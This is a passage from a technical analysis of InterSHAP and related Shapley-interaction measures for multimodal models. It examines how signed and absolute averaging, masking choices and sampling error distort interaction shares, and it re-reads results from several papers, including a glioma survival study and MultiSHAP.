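The absolute score and the average share are both averages of the four shares, but the absolute score weights each data point by the total size of its effects, which is 0.5 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.1 for D. Point D therefore gets one eighteenth of the weight in the absolute score and a quarter in the average share. If the output at D were 0.501 instead of 0.6, the inputs would hardly affect the output there, but the average share would still be 49%. The absolute score would fall to 29% and the signed score to 8%.

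If the output at D were exactly 0.5, its share would be 0/0, and the analyst would need a rule for such points before averaging. The other two formulas would include three zeros. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, handle the problem by keeping the signed parts. They explain image–text classifiers with the same two main effects and interaction value, but use percentages only for display. To find predictions that rely on the modalities in an unusual way, they compare the three signed numbers with those of other data points. This comparison can distinguish two data points that have the same percentages if one has synergy and the other redundancy.

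A paper may report only "InterSHAP" without fully specifying the formula. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* states that the interaction values are aggregated over the dataset or computed per sample, but its formula does not specify whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. On the four invented points, one order gives 14% and the other gives 33%. The paper's comparison of its own models is fair as long as they all use the same formula, but their scores cannot safely be compared with those in MSCR.

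### Real interactions that cancel

Wenderoth and colleagues average signed values so that opposing effects can cancel across the dataset, which they say prevents inflated scores. This is a good reason when the opposing effects are sampling errors, because taking absolute values turns zero-mean errors into a positive bias. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) notes that the absolute value of a normal estimate follows a folded normal distribution.

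But the formula treats an error the same way as a real interaction whose direction varies. One example is the model that receives the same bit twice and predicts "yes" if either copy is 1. With the predicted class as the output, its interaction value is −0.5 at (1, 1) and 0.5 at (0, 0). If the two points are equally common, these values average to zero, so the signed score is 0%. The absolute score is 50% and the average share is 67%. A reader who sees only the 0% could conclude that the model adds up its inputs, even though it departs from addition at every data point.

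Single features have the same problem. *φ-Table* (2025) proves that a feature can have a positive average absolute Shapley value and yet no overall direction, meaning that its coefficient is zero when a linear model is fitted to the outputs. The paper reports importance and direction as separate quantities. An analyst can do the same for interactions by reporting both $\bar I$ and $\overline{|I|}$. In the four-point table they are 0.05 and 0.15, so two thirds of the interaction cancels. The gap between them should shrink as the analyst adds replacement draws if sampling error causes it, but it will remain if real interactions cancel.

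Cancellation also makes the signed score sensitive to the number of data points. Suppose the true average interaction is zero, but exact interaction values vary between data points with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the total effect in the denominator is about 0.4. With 138 data points, the average absolute value of $\bar I$ is about $0.8 \times 0.1/\sqrt{138} = 0.007$, so the signed score is typically 1.7% instead of zero. With 3,262 data points, it is about 0.35%. This error comes from which data points are in the test set, so more replacement draws would not reduce it.

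Those are the sizes of two test sets in *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning*. On the larger set, of intensive-care records, the new training objective raised the average score over 15 training runs from 1.3% to 2.5%. The paper describes the score as too noisy to compare methods on the 138 sarcasm clips and on another set of 686 clips. It attributes the noise to the small test sets, which fits the calculation above if the paper used signed averages.

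### Why one fixed output gives 50%

Main effects can also cancel, which can raise the signed score. In the most extreme case, almost every model gets the same score.

Suppose the analyst explains one fixed output $f$ for all data points, such as the probability of "malignant", and uses the whole dataset of $N$ points as the background. Masking one modality replaces it with that modality from every row in turn. Masking both replaces them with whole pairs. Two averages then determine everything:

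$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} f(x_1^{i}, x_2^{i}), \qquad B = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} f(x_1^{i}, x_2^{j})$$

$A$ is the model's average output on the real pairs, and $B$ is its average output on all possible combinations of a first modality and a second modality. The ordinary output $v(1,2)$ averages to $A$. The base value is also $A$, because it is the average output over whole pairs from the same dataset. To average $v(1)$ over the dataset, the analyst combines every first modality with every second one, which gives $B$, and $v(2)$ gives $B$ for the same reason. Writing $d$ for $A - B$, the formulas for two modalities become

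$$\begin{aligned}
\bar m_1 &= B - A = -d\\
\bar m_2 &= B - A = -d\\
\bar I &= A - B - B + A = 2d
\end{aligned}$$

and the signed score is

$$\frac{2|d|}{2|d| + |d| + |d|} = 50\%$$

The model has dropped out of the formula. Its behaviour affects $d$, but $d$ cancels in the division.

The product model $f = x_1x_2$, with means of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 0.5, has $A = 2.5$ and $B = 2$. Its average main effects are −0.5 each, and its average interaction value is 1. The three models that differ only on mixed pairs of bits all have $A = 0.5$, but their $B$ values are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 respectively. If the output is always the probability of "yes", their signed scores, in the same order, are 50%, undefined and 50%. Their shares at the data point (1, 1) are instead 100%, 0% and 33%.

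The score is undefined when $A = B$. This happens for any additive model, and for any model if each combination of the two modalities is as common in the data as it would be if they were independent. Fumagalli and colleagues state more generally that every main effect and interaction averages to zero when the inputs are independent. In a finite sample of independent modalities, $A$ and $B$ usually differ slightly by chance, and the score is then exactly 50% again. For an additive model, rounding errors may produce any percentage.

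Other ways of masking fail differently. If the analyst masks both modalities with values from separate rows, the base value is $B$ instead of $A$. The average main effects are then zero, the average interaction value is $d$, and every model with a nonzero $d$ scores 100%. Perfect conditional masking makes all four averages equal to $A$, so the score is always 0/0. If the background comes from the training data and the scores from a test set, the 50% score is only approximate, which makes the problem harder to recognise.

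### Outputs that keep the signed score informative

Using the predicted class's probability avoids the failure because the explained output changes with the data point. The ordinary output then averages to the model's mean confidence in its own predictions, which is normally well above the average base value. In one of Wenderoth and colleagues' synthetic experiments, the average output is 0.993 and the base value is about 0.5, so the averaged parts must add up to about 0.493 and cannot all cancel. For exclusive-or, the signed score is then 100%, whereas a fixed output gives 0/0.

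This protection depends on the model predicting more than one class. If a disease is rare, a classifier may give every patient a risk below 50% and so predict "healthy" for all of them. The predicted class is then a fixed output, and the score is again 50% or undefined. An analyst should count the predicted classes before interpreting a signed score close to 50%.

An alternative is to explain the probability of each data point's true class. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) defines global Shapley values this way, by averaging the signed values over labelled data. The global values sum to the accuracy of labels sampled from the model's predicted probabilities, minus the accuracy when the model instead receives inputs from another data point chosen at random. This method needs labels, and a confident mistake can contribute negative values.

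Regression and survival models have no predicted class, so the absolute score is the simplest choice for them, though it needs enough replacement draws to keep its bias small. Squaring also prevents positive and negative values from cancelling. *CIMLA* (2023), a method for finding differences between causal networks, takes the root mean square of per-sample Shapley values because this recovers the absolute size of each coefficient in a linear model with independent inputs of unit variance. Applying the same procedure to the parts in the four-point table gives an interaction share of 29%. The root mean square gives large effects more weight than the absolute score does, and sampling error also inflates it.

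In the variance-based version by Fumagalli and colleagues, a coalition's value is the variance of the masked output over the dataset. For exclusive-or with a fixed output, the masked output is always 0.5 if either modality is missing, so its variance is zero. All the variance appears when both modalities are present, so the interaction gets 100%. If the inputs are independent, each part is the variance of one main effect or interaction. If they are correlated, covariances between the parts distort the result.

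### The formula in the glioma study

Swift and colleagues explain log-risk, a single fixed output for all patients. The signed formula would have suited them badly because they mask with the average vector, so the main effects and interaction of a model that is linear in its inputs would all average to zero. They instead print an absolute formula, which sums the absolute parts over all patients before dividing, and call the result global InterSHAP. This choice is defensible, but the result is not the global score of Wenderoth and colleagues, and its parts also differ.

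The printed formula counts half of the interaction value twice, because it adds that half to full Shapley values, which already include it. The table shows a recalculation of the paper's worked example, which has a base value of 0, coalition values of 0.4 for the slide and 0.6 for the genes, and an output of 1.05.

| Part | As printed | Recomputed with their formula | InterSHAP's convention |
|---|---|---|---|
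| Slide | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.40 |
| Genes | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.60 |
| Interaction | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Sum | 1.05 | 1.075 | 1.05 |
| Interaction share | 2.4% | 2.3% | 4.8% |

The 0.6 printed for the genes is the main effect, not the Shapley value, so the printed parts add up to the output by accident.

If all the parts are positive and InterSHAP's convention gives a share of $s$, the printed formula gives

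$$\frac{s}{2 + s}$$

On the four-point table, where one interaction is negative, the absolute score falls from 33% to 18%.

Sampling error cannot explain the gap between the 33% that this formula gives for exclusive-or and the reported 99.7%. Most likely, the code follows InterSHAP's convention and the paper misstates it, in which case the reported 3 to 5% for the glioma models needs no correction. If the code instead follows the printed formula, the lowest glioma score, 3.0%, would be roughly 6% under InterSHAP's convention, and the highest, 4.8%, would be between 8 and 10%, depending on the signs of the parts. The models would still be mostly additive, so the paper's main conclusion holds either way.

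The paper also seems to mix formulas. It reports a score of 4.82 ± 4.65% for its simplest network and attributes the large spread to differences between patients. A formula that pools all patients before dividing produces no such spread, so this score looks like an average of per-patient shares. Cross-validation of the same kind of network gave 1.05 ± 0.07%, and the paper does not explain why this is so much lower. Different formulas may be the reason, though different patients and newly trained models could also contribute. The paper also mentions negative InterSHAP values as a sign of redundancy, which a formula made of absolute values cannot produce. Running the public code on the worked example and on exclusive-or could settle these questions.

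### The synergy ratio in MultiSHAP

Instead of comparing interactions with main effects, an analyst can ask whether positive or negative interactions dominate. Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, do this for models that read images and text. They cut each image into 49 patches and the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each patch and each token is a player, and the method estimates a Shapley interaction for every pair of a patch and a token. The synergy ratio of a sample is

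$$R = \frac{\text{sum of positive interactions}}{\text{sum of all absolute interactions}}$$

Wang and Wang read a ratio $R$ above 0.5 as a sign that the model relies mainly on image and text working together, and a lower ratio as a sign that suppression dominates. For a dataset, they average $R$ over the samples and report how many samples exceed 0.5. The formula leaves out main effects, so a model that hardly combines its inputs can have the same ratio as one that depends on combining them.

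The ratio can be rewritten using the interaction values $\phi$ of the pairs:

$$R = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sum \phi}{2\sum |\phi|}$$

If the estimates consist only of noise that is equally often positive and negative, the signed sum stays small while the absolute sum grows with every pair, so $R$ is close to 0.5. Noise also hides strong patterns. If all pairs in an image have a true interaction of 0.01, the true $R$ is 1, but normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each estimate lowers the measured $R$ to about 0.62.

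The ten published examples lie between 0.41 and 0.62, and the averages for the four datasets lie between 0.515 and 0.558. These values could reflect weak interactions, a real balance of positive and negative ones, or strong patterns that noise has moved towards 0.5. The method samples 128 coalitions per image, but only coalitions that contain neither member of a pair can be used to estimate that pair's interaction. Depending on how the coalitions are drawn, about 32 to 43 are usable for each pair.

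Noise alone does not obviously explain all the results. With 10 tokens and 490 pairs, independent errors would keep $R$ between about 0.44 and 0.56 in 95% of samples, and some of the examples fall outside that range. But each sampled coalition is used for many pairs, so the errors are not independent, which widens the range by an unknown amount. Wang and Wang also selected the examples to illustrate different patterns. The dataset averages are better evidence of a small excess of positive interactions, because each covers 500 samples and exceeds 0.5 by 1.6 to 2.9 times the standard deviation between random seeds. Even so, masking replaces the hidden patches with zeros, which could shift many interactions in the same direction.

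(Some of the published sums are also inconsistent. In three of the ten examples, the positive and negative interactions do not add up to the stated total, and in two of these the stated total is too high by about 15 and 17. The ratios for those two appear to use the correct sum.)

Noise also complicates comparisons between groups. In a dataset of facial photographs of people with rare genetic diseases, the average ratio is 0.61 for Cornelia de Lange syndrome, whose facial features are very distinctive, 0.59 for Noonan syndrome, and 0.54 for Angelman syndrome, the least distinctive of the three. Wang and Wang conclude that image and text interact more strongly when the face is more informative. But the same order could arise if the true ratios were identical and the interactions were larger for the more distinctive faces, because noise would then pull their ratios less towards 0.5.

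The simplest way to separate noise from signal is to estimate the interactions twice with independently sampled coalitions and correlate the two sets of values across the pairs. The correlation would be near zero for noise and positive for real interactions. Another check is to add draws. In the example with a true ratio of 1, four times as many draws would raise the measured ratio from 0.62 to 0.73. Under pure noise, extra draws shrink positive and negative estimates equally, so the ratio continues to scatter around 0.5.

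Wang and Wang do not report an error for each pair or compare $R$ with the values expected from pure noise. That comparison would need no further model runs. For each sampled coalition, the analyst multiplies all its contributions to the interaction estimates by 1 or −1, chosen at random, and then recalculates $R$. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of ratios to expect if the interactions had no consistent sign. Because all pairs in a coalition change sign together, the range also accounts for their correlated errors. A ratio of 0.62 would be evidence of synergy only if it lay outside that range.

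## What the InterSHAP experiments show about local and global scores

Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on artificial data, where the correct share is sometimes known. They compared the global score, which averages signed values over the dataset before dividing, with the local score, which averages the per-sample shares. The local scores were further from the correct shares, and they suspected that masking error was the cause. Their published numbers support this explanation for a hand-coded function but do not establish the cause for trained networks.

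### The synthetic data

Each dataset has 20,000 data points and two modalities, vectors of 110 and 90 numbers. For each point, Wenderoth and colleagues draw two fair bits and use their exclusive-or as the label. To hide the bits in noise, they replace each 1 with a vector of random numbers with a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 1, and each 0 with a similar vector with a mean of −0.35. They then use a random matrix to convert each vector to the length of its modality. A network can recover a bit from the whole vector but not from any single number in it.

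The four settings differ in where the bits go. To check the design, Wenderoth and colleagues also trained networks on one modality at a time. The table gives each network's macro-F1, for which guessing would score about 50.

| Setting | Location of the two bits | Modality 1 only | Modality 2 only | Both modalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information in one only | Both in modality 1, noise in modality 2 | 99.5 | 49.3 | 99.5 |
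| Both needed | One in each modality | 50.3 | 51.8 | 92.4 |
| Same information in both | Both bits in both modalities | 96.7 | 91.4 | 97.4 |
| Random labels | Nowhere | 49.6 | 51.0 | 50.0 |

The experiments scored two kinds of model. The first is the exclusive-or function itself, which works on the bits and always answers correctly with full confidence. It applies only to the first two settings, because in the others it is unclear which bits it should use. The second is a small three-layer network, trained on 14,000 of the points with three random seeds.

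Drawing replacements from the training data largely avoids systematic masking error in these experiments. The modalities are independent in every setting except the one where both carry the same information, so replacing one of them produces a combination that could have occurred in the data.

### Global and local scores

| Setting and model | Global score | Local score |
|---|---|---|
| Information in one only, function (true share 0%) | 0.0% | 1.8% |
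| Both needed, function (true share 100%) | 99.7% | 96.9% |
| Information in one only, network | 0.2% | 3.4 ± 5.2% |
| Both needed, network | 98.0% | 85.8 ± 12.1% |
| Same information in both, network | 38.6% | 37.3 ± 25.0% |
| Random labels, network | 57.8% | 40.0 ± 13.3% |

The ± figures are standard deviations, which Wenderoth and colleagues interpret as differences between data points. (The 2024 version of the paper lists 2.6% instead of 0.2% in one of its tables, and a sentence in the later text still mentions the old figure.)

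The global score is also correctly low for a network that has not learned to combine the modalities. A network that joins them only just before its output layer cannot learn exclusive-or. Where both modalities are needed, its macro-F1 is 49.7 and its global score is 0.5%.

Swift and colleagues repeated the synthetic test with survival data and found an interaction share below 1% when one modality was enough, and 30 to 50% when both carried the same information. They counted the second result as a success because it matched the original experiment, but nobody has derived a correct value for redundant data. They do not report separate local scores for these tests.

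### Three and four modalities

For more than two modalities, Wenderoth and colleagues report only global scores. When the label depends on all modalities, the network's share falls to 88.8% with three and 64.1% with four. One reason they suggest is that the label is "true" only if exactly one bit is 1, so two 1s make it "false" whatever the remaining bits are. The other is that the networks learn the task less well, with a macro-F1 of 79.2 for three modalities and 76.4 for four. They could not rule out that InterSHAP itself contributes to the fall.

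One way to find out is to calculate the score of a perfect model with unlimited draws. With three modalities, the signed averages are 0.172 for each pair's interaction value and −0.016 for each main effect, which gives a share of 91.7%. The table also includes parity, a rule that gives "true" for any odd number of 1s, because the paper's pseudocode for generating labels chains exclusive-or operations, which would produce parity.

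| Modalities | Perfect model, exactly one 1 | Perfect model, parity | Reported for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |
| 3 | 91.7% | 75% | 88.8% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 66.7% | 64.1% |

If the label follows the "exactly one" rule, the rule explains most of the fall at three modalities but only about a third at four. The rest probably comes from imperfect learning.

Under parity, InterSHAP would cause much of the fall. No pair of modalities carries any information about the parity of three bits, so the whole effect belongs to the three together. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza et al., 2026) proves that the Shapley interaction index nevertheless gives each pair a value of 1/4 or −1/4. In InterSHAP's matrix, each main effect then has to be −1/12 to keep the total right, and the score is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25) = 75%. With three or more modalities,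 a model that works entirely by combining them can therefore score below 100%.

### Testing the masking explanation

Wenderoth and colleagues say masking error likely caused the function's gaps in the two-modality case. They think this error averages out over the dataset but remains visible at single data points. They attribute the networks' larger spread to the networks' own behaviour. They did not vary the mask or the number of draws, so both explanations remain untested.

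Every combination of bits is an ordinary input to the exclusive-or function, so unlimited draws would give scores of exactly 0% and 100%. A base value that was wrong by the same amount at every point would also shift the global score, but the global score for the first setting is 0.0%. The remaining possible explanation is random error whose sign varies between data points.

Let $\delta$ be the typical size of the error in a difference between two masked coalition values, such as $v(2) - v(\emptyset)$. When the function ignores modality 2, the true main effect of modality 1 is 0.5 and the other two parts are zero. The error gives both of them a size of about $\delta$, so

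$$\frac{\delta}{0.5 + 2\delta} = 0.018 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta = 0.0093$$

When the function needs both modalities, the true interaction value is 0.5 and the error creates two false main effects:

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 2\delta} = 0.969 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta = 0.0080$$

A single error of 0.0087 gives local scores of 1.7% and 96.6%, both within 0.3 percentage points of the reported ones. That the same small error reproduces both a score that is too high and one that is too low is good evidence for sampling error. The noise formula for separate draws, $0.564/\sqrt n$, gives an error of this size at about 4,200 draws per coalition. This number is only a guide, because if all data points shared one background set, the error would be a single random outcome that a much smaller or larger set could also have produced.

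The 1.8% also suggests that the coalitions did not share replacement draws, because sharing them would have made this interaction value exactly zero. Either $v(2)$ and $v(\emptyset)$ used different rows, or the base value came from a separate calculation. Readers should be able to tell which from the public code.

The global score of 99.7% fits less well. If the local errors were independent, averaging them over 3,000 test points would give about 99.9%. Averaging over a few hundred points would give a score closer to 99.7%, but Wenderoth and colleagues do not say how many points they scored.

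Sampling error can be much larger than in this experiment. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) resampled the background data and recalculated interaction scores for pairs of features known to interact. The standard deviation across repeats was 31% of the average score for k-SII, an index based on Shapley interactions, and 27% for the paper's own method. By comparison, an error of 0.0087 in the exclusive-or function is only about 3% of its interaction value.

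### Three causes in the networks

In a network, sampling error is mixed with real differences between data points. A local score can differ from the global one because of random errors, because real effects have opposite signs and cancel in the global average, or because the local score gives every data point the same weight, no matter how small its effects are.

The gap between the global and local scores is clearest in the setting that needs both modalities, where the global score is 98.0% and the local score is 85.8%. In Wenderoth and colleagues' breakdown, the average interaction value is 0.45 and the main effects add up to about 0.01. For a local score of 85.8% with the same interaction value, the average absolute sizes of the two main effects would have to add up to about 0.074.

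Sampling error probably accounts for only a small part of this gap. An output between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, and the masked exclusive-or function reaches that maximum because it returns 0 and 1 equally often. With the same number of draws, the network's coalition values should be no noisier than the function's. Noise of that size would add at most about 0.017 to the 0.074. Sampling error could explain the whole gap only if the network's score came from about 200 draws per coalition, compared with about 4,200 for the function. The number of draws is unpublished, so this is possible, but the paper describes a single procedure for both.

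Cancellation could explain the gap between the global and local scores without any noise. Suppose the interaction value is 0.45 at every point, and the two main effects are 0.04 and −0.04 at half of the points, with the signs swapped at the other half. The main effects average to zero across the dataset, so the global score is 100%. At each point, the interaction's share is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.04 + 0.04), so the local score is 85%.

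With random labels, cancellation is likely to be even stronger. The average interaction value is 0.18 and the average main effects are 0.09 and 0.03. A local share of 40% would require absolute main effects totaling about 0.27, more than twice the signed total of 0.12. This is plausible because training on random labels doesn't push the network to respond to a modality in a consistent direction. Equal weighting probably also contributes. The network's average confidence is only 79.8%, so some points must have small total effects, and minor changes at those points can greatly change the share.

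When only one modality carries information, the standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points is larger than the average share of 3.4%. Shares cannot be negative, so most samples must lie below the average and a minority far above it. For example, 95% of samples with a share of 2.2% and 5% with a share of 26% would give both figures. If the total effect were 0.5 for each sample in the first group and 0.05 for each in the second, weighting samples by their effects would lower the average from 3.4% to 2.3%. Cancellation or noise would still have to explain the gap between 2.3% and the global 0.2%.

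The global and local scores are closest when both modalities carry the same information, but this agreement is misleading because the local scores vary so widely. Their standard deviation is 25 points, close to the 29 points expected if they were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The average of 37.3% is therefore a poor estimate of any particular data point's score. Some of the spread may be systematic masking error, because random replacement gives the network two contradictory copies of the bits, which never happened in training.

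Wenderoth and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second family of datasets, in which each modality has a part of its own and a part that both modalities share. The label depends on whether a sum of selected numbers exceeds 0.5.

| Numbers that determine the label | Global score | Local score |
|---|---|---|
| Modality 1's own part | 2.6% | 9.3 ± 10.2% |
| Modality 2's own part | 2.3% | 9.0 ± 12.7% |
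| First mixture of the own parts | 9.7% | 14.7 ± 9.9% |
| Second mixture of the own parts | 7.1% | 13.8 ± 9.8% |
| Both own parts | 15.1% | 22.1 ± 11.2% |
| Shared part | 10.5% | 22.3 ± 13.3% |

The local score is higher in every row, by 5 to 12 points. It also reverses the order of the last two rows, though by only 0.2 points. These datasets cannot show which score is more accurate, because the correct shares are unknown. Even when the label depends on both modalities, it comes from a sum, so a network could add up the evidence in log-odds and show an interaction only after converting the total to a probability.

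If all three parts were pure noise, with equal independent errors in $v(1)$, $v(2)$ and the base value, the average share would be about 36%. Noise therefore tends to move shares toward 36%, and it would barely change the 38.6% for redundant data. In both families, every local score is closer to 36% than the matching global score. But real effects that change sign from point to point can also raise low shares and reduce high ones, so this pattern alone is not enough to identify the cause.

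### An experiment to separate the causes

An experiment could separate these causes by varying the number of draws and calculating several scores from the same coalition values. It would use the existing functions and networks, all 3,000 test points, and between 100 and 6,400 draws per coalition. One version would draw rows separately for each coalition, and the other would use the same rows for all coalitions.

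For the exclusive-or function, the sampling explanation predicts that if each coalition has its own draws, increasing them from 100 to 6,400 per coalition should raise the local score from 82% to 97% where both modalities are needed, and lower it from 9% to 1% where the function ignores modality 2. If all coalitions use the same rows, the local score where the function ignores modality 2 should be 0% even with 100 draws.

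Wenderoth and colleagues' explanation would be wrong if the local scores did not move towards 0% and 100% as the number of draws increased. If using the same rows did not remove the false interaction, the code would probably contain an error. Using the same rows should make no difference where both modalities are needed. Aghilar and colleagues derive a condition under which shared draws reduce the variance of an interaction estimate, and exclusive-or does not meet it because its masked outputs are uncorrelated.

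Scoring the networks requires a reference score with almost no sampling error. By a general bound that Aghilar and colleagues use, about 24,000 random draws would keep all three masked coalition values for a data point within 0.01 of their true values with 95% probability. Using the whole training set as the background is simpler, after removing a few rows so that the four combinations of bits are equally common. If those rows were kept, small imbalances among the 14,000 rows would typically give even the perfect exclusive-or function a score of about 98%. Each network would have to be run about 84 million times, which is manageable for networks this small.

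The analyst would then use the reference values to calculate the signed dataset score, the absolute dataset score and the average per-sample share, with each comparison isolating one cause.

| Comparison | Cause it measures |
|---|---|
| Average share with few draws and with the full background | Sampling error |
| Signed and absolute dataset scores, full background | Cancellation of real effects |
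| Absolute dataset score and average share, full background | Equal weighting of data points |

If the average share for the network that needs both modalities stayed near 86% with the full background, that would confirm that the gap reflects the model. A rise to about 98% would mean that the gap was sampling error.

A larger background does not remove systematic masking error, so another comparison is needed for the redundant data. The analyst knows the hidden bits in these data and can restrict the replacements to training points with the same bits as the data point. If either copy alone is enough for the network, $v(1)$ and $v(2)$ would be close to the full output, and the interaction value would change from the reported 0.19 to about −0.48. The share would be about 33%, only a few points below the published 38.6%, so the analyst would have to compare the signed interaction values to notice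 the change.

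## Choosing between a dataset score and per-sample scores

Wenderoth and colleagues recommend global InterSHAP for an overall score and local InterSHAP for individual data points. This is sensible because an average over thousands of patients can't explain the prediction for one of them, but the local estimate can be inaccurate. With 100 replacement draws per coalition, a perfect exclusive-or model gets an average per-sample share of about 82% instead of 100%. An analyst who cares about a single data point has to accept an estimate of that quality or use more draws.

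It is more useful to start from the question.

| Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Does one model or training method combine the modalities more than another? | A dataset score with a stated formula |
| Why did the model make this prediction? | The data point's signed main effects and interaction value, with intervals |
| For which data points does the model combine its modalities? | Signed values averaged by class or subgroup |
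| Do interactions make the model more accurate? | EMAP, which compares a model with its own additive part |
| Do the data contain information that only the combination reveals? | Partial information decomposition |

### Comparing models or training methods

A dataset score works well for comparing models because it gives one number per model and averages out much of the random error. The analyst must use the same formula, output, mask and background rows for every model. Training is also random, so the analyst should train each model several times and treat each run's score as one observation.

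*Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* follows this last piece of advice. It tests the MIIB training method with and without an objective meant to encourage synergy, using 15 random seeds. With the objective, the average score rose from 5.78% to 7.32% on UR-FUNNY, a humour recognition dataset, and from 1.34% to 2.54% on intensive-care records. Paired t-tests gave p-values of 0.018 and 0.003. The published test statistics imply 95% intervals of roughly 0.3 to 2.8 points for the first gain and 0.5 to 1.9 points for the second. These intervals account for variation between training runs but not for the choice of mask.

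In MSCR, Chen and colleagues compare their method with MCR, an earlier method for balancing a model's use of its modalities. They report dataset scores for three datasets, with three training runs on each. The table lists all these gains alongside the differences from changing the mask in the glioma study.

| Comparison | Lower score | Higher score | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
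| MIIB without and with the synergy objective, UR-FUNNY | 5.78% | 7.32% | 1.54 | 1.3 |
| MIIB without and with the synergy objective, intensive care | 1.34% | 2.54% | 1.20 | 1.9 |
| MCR and MSCR, CREMA-D (acted emotions) | 5.22% | 10.31% | 5.09 | 2.0 |
| MCR and MSCR, AVE (everyday events) | 4.74% | 9.16% | 4.42 | 1.9 |
| MCR and MSCR, UCF101 (human actions) | 12.10% | 18.21% | 6.11 | 1.5 |
| Mean and shuffled replacements, same glioma model | 3.03% | 3.51% | 0.48 | 1.2 |
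| Mean and zero replacements, same glioma model | 3.03% | 12.13% | 9.10 | 4.0 |

Every gain is larger than the difference between two reasonable masks but smaller than the difference between a reasonable mask and a bad one. Neither paper states which mask or how many draws it used where it presents these scores, so a reader can't tell which of the last two rows is the better comparison for the gains.

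Even a poor mask can allow a fair comparison between models if it is fixed and its error affects them about equally. For example, if the mask adds three points to both models' scores, true scores of 5% and 7% come out as 8% and 10%, and the two-point difference is preserved. The errors are more likely to be similar if the analyst masks the raw inputs, or features that the models share, because the models then receive identical masked data. They are less likely to be similar if one model learned during training how to respond to masked inputs.

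The MIIB comparison probably meets these conditions if the masking happened at the raw inputs, since the two versions differ in only one training objective. The glioma study meets the condition about shared features, because all four models read the same two vectors for each patient. Swift and colleagues found that the cross-attention model scored 1.79 points below the simplest network (95% interval 0.46 to 3.12). Their evidence is weaker for the broader claim that better models show no more interaction and often less. They report a rank correlation of −0.80 between performance and interaction, but with only four models, a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, arises by chance a third of the time.

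MSCR does not meet the condition about training. It shuffles one modality's features between samples, which creates the same kind of mismatched pairs as marginal masking, and penalises the part of the model that joins the modalities if the prediction changes much. MCR also shuffles features, but it uses the shuffled features to train the encoders, which process each modality separately, so only MSCR teaches the joining part to ignore the shuffling.

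The architecture is a more basic problem. In the default version of both models, the part that joins the modalities only adds one linear projection of each, so the raw score for each class is a video part plus an audio part. The interaction value for these raw scores is zero under any mask whose replacement values don't depend on the inputs kept, regardless of the training method. However, InterSHAP normally explains probabilities, and converting raw scores to probabilities creates interactions. If the published scores come from the default version, as the labels in the paper suggest, all of the 10.3% on CREMA-D must come from the conversion or from error.

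Changes in confidence could then account for the gain. Take a two-class model that starts at log-odds of 0 and adds the same amount for each modality. The interaction share on the probability scale is 5.4% if each modality adds 0.5, and 10.2% if each adds 0.75. The model is more confident in the second case but still exactly additive in log-odds. Its interaction values are also negative, so the higher share would mean more redundancy. MSCR plausibly has this effect, because one of its objectives rewards a joint prediction whose loss is lower than the average loss of two single-modality predictions, and making correct joint predictions more confident lowers their loss.

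Chen and colleagues have a second line of evidence. When both single-modality predictors are wrong on CREMA-D, the joint prediction is right 10.0% of the time with MSCR and 5.9% with MCR. A model can achieve this improvement by adding the scores from the two modalities. If anger scores highest on the video, disgust scores highest on the sound, and fear is a close second on both, then fear has the highest total. Chen and colleagues also ran this test with a Transformer joining the modalities, which can create interactions in the raw scores, and the rate rose from 11.8% to 25.7%. Running InterSHAP on the raw scores of those models would be a much better test of synergy than the published one.

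### Explaining one prediction

A share alone explains a single prediction poorly because it omits the direction of the interaction and the size of the total effect. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of returning to hospital at 0.83, with a base value of 0.50. The doctor's notes add 0.20, the scan adds 0.08 and the interaction adds 0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.12. The interaction's share is 15%, which suggests that the model's use of the notes depends on the scan. But the interval around the signed value includes zero, so there may be no interaction. The interval covers only sampling error, so the analyst should also report the interaction value under a second mask.

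The glioma study shows how easily per-sample shares can be overinterpreted. Patients' scores varied by about as much as their mean, at 4.82 ± 4.65% for the simplest network and 3.03 ± 2.64% for the cross-attention model, while retraining with other seeds changed the scores much less. Swift and colleagues split the patients at the median score. Median survival was 33.6 months for those above it and 114.0 months for the rest. The hazard ratio was 1.96, meaning that the higher-scoring patients' risk of dying at any given time was about twice as high. Adjusting for age, sex, tumour type and ability to function in daily life reduced the ratio to 1.42.

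Swift and colleagues warn against treating a correlation between the score and survival as independent evidence about prognosis. They expect such a correlation because the score is computed from the predictions of a model trained to predict survival. A biological reading, they say, would require data from other hospitals, comparison with known genetic markers and agreement between different models, none of which they have. They speculate that a high score marks patients whose slide and genes give conflicting signals.

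The mask may strengthen the correlation. Suppose a model's log-risk, measured from its base value, is

$$d_1 + d_2 + 0.1\,d_1 d_2$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are a patient's deviations from the mean slide and the mean genes. A patient with deviations of 0.5 and 0.5 has an interaction share of 2.4%, and a patient with deviations of 2 and 2 has a share of 9.1%. The model treats both by the same rule. The second patient is simply further from the mean that serves as the replacement.

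In this cohort, 88% of patients have lower-grade tumours, so the mean mostly reflects them, and patients with the deadlier glioblastoma are likely to lie further from it. Consistent with this, glioblastoma made up 16.4% of the high-score group and 7.3% of the low-score group. However, the paper also reports that scores did not differ between the two tumour types (p = 0.86), which is hard to reconcile with these percentages. Tumour type can't fully explain the link between score and survival, since that link was strongest among the lower-grade patients, but distance from the mean could matter within that group too.

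An analyst could check this by masking each patient with the mean of their own tumour type, or by adding each patient's distance from the mean to the survival analysis. If the hazard ratio then fell towards 1, the score would mostly be measuring how unusual a patient is.

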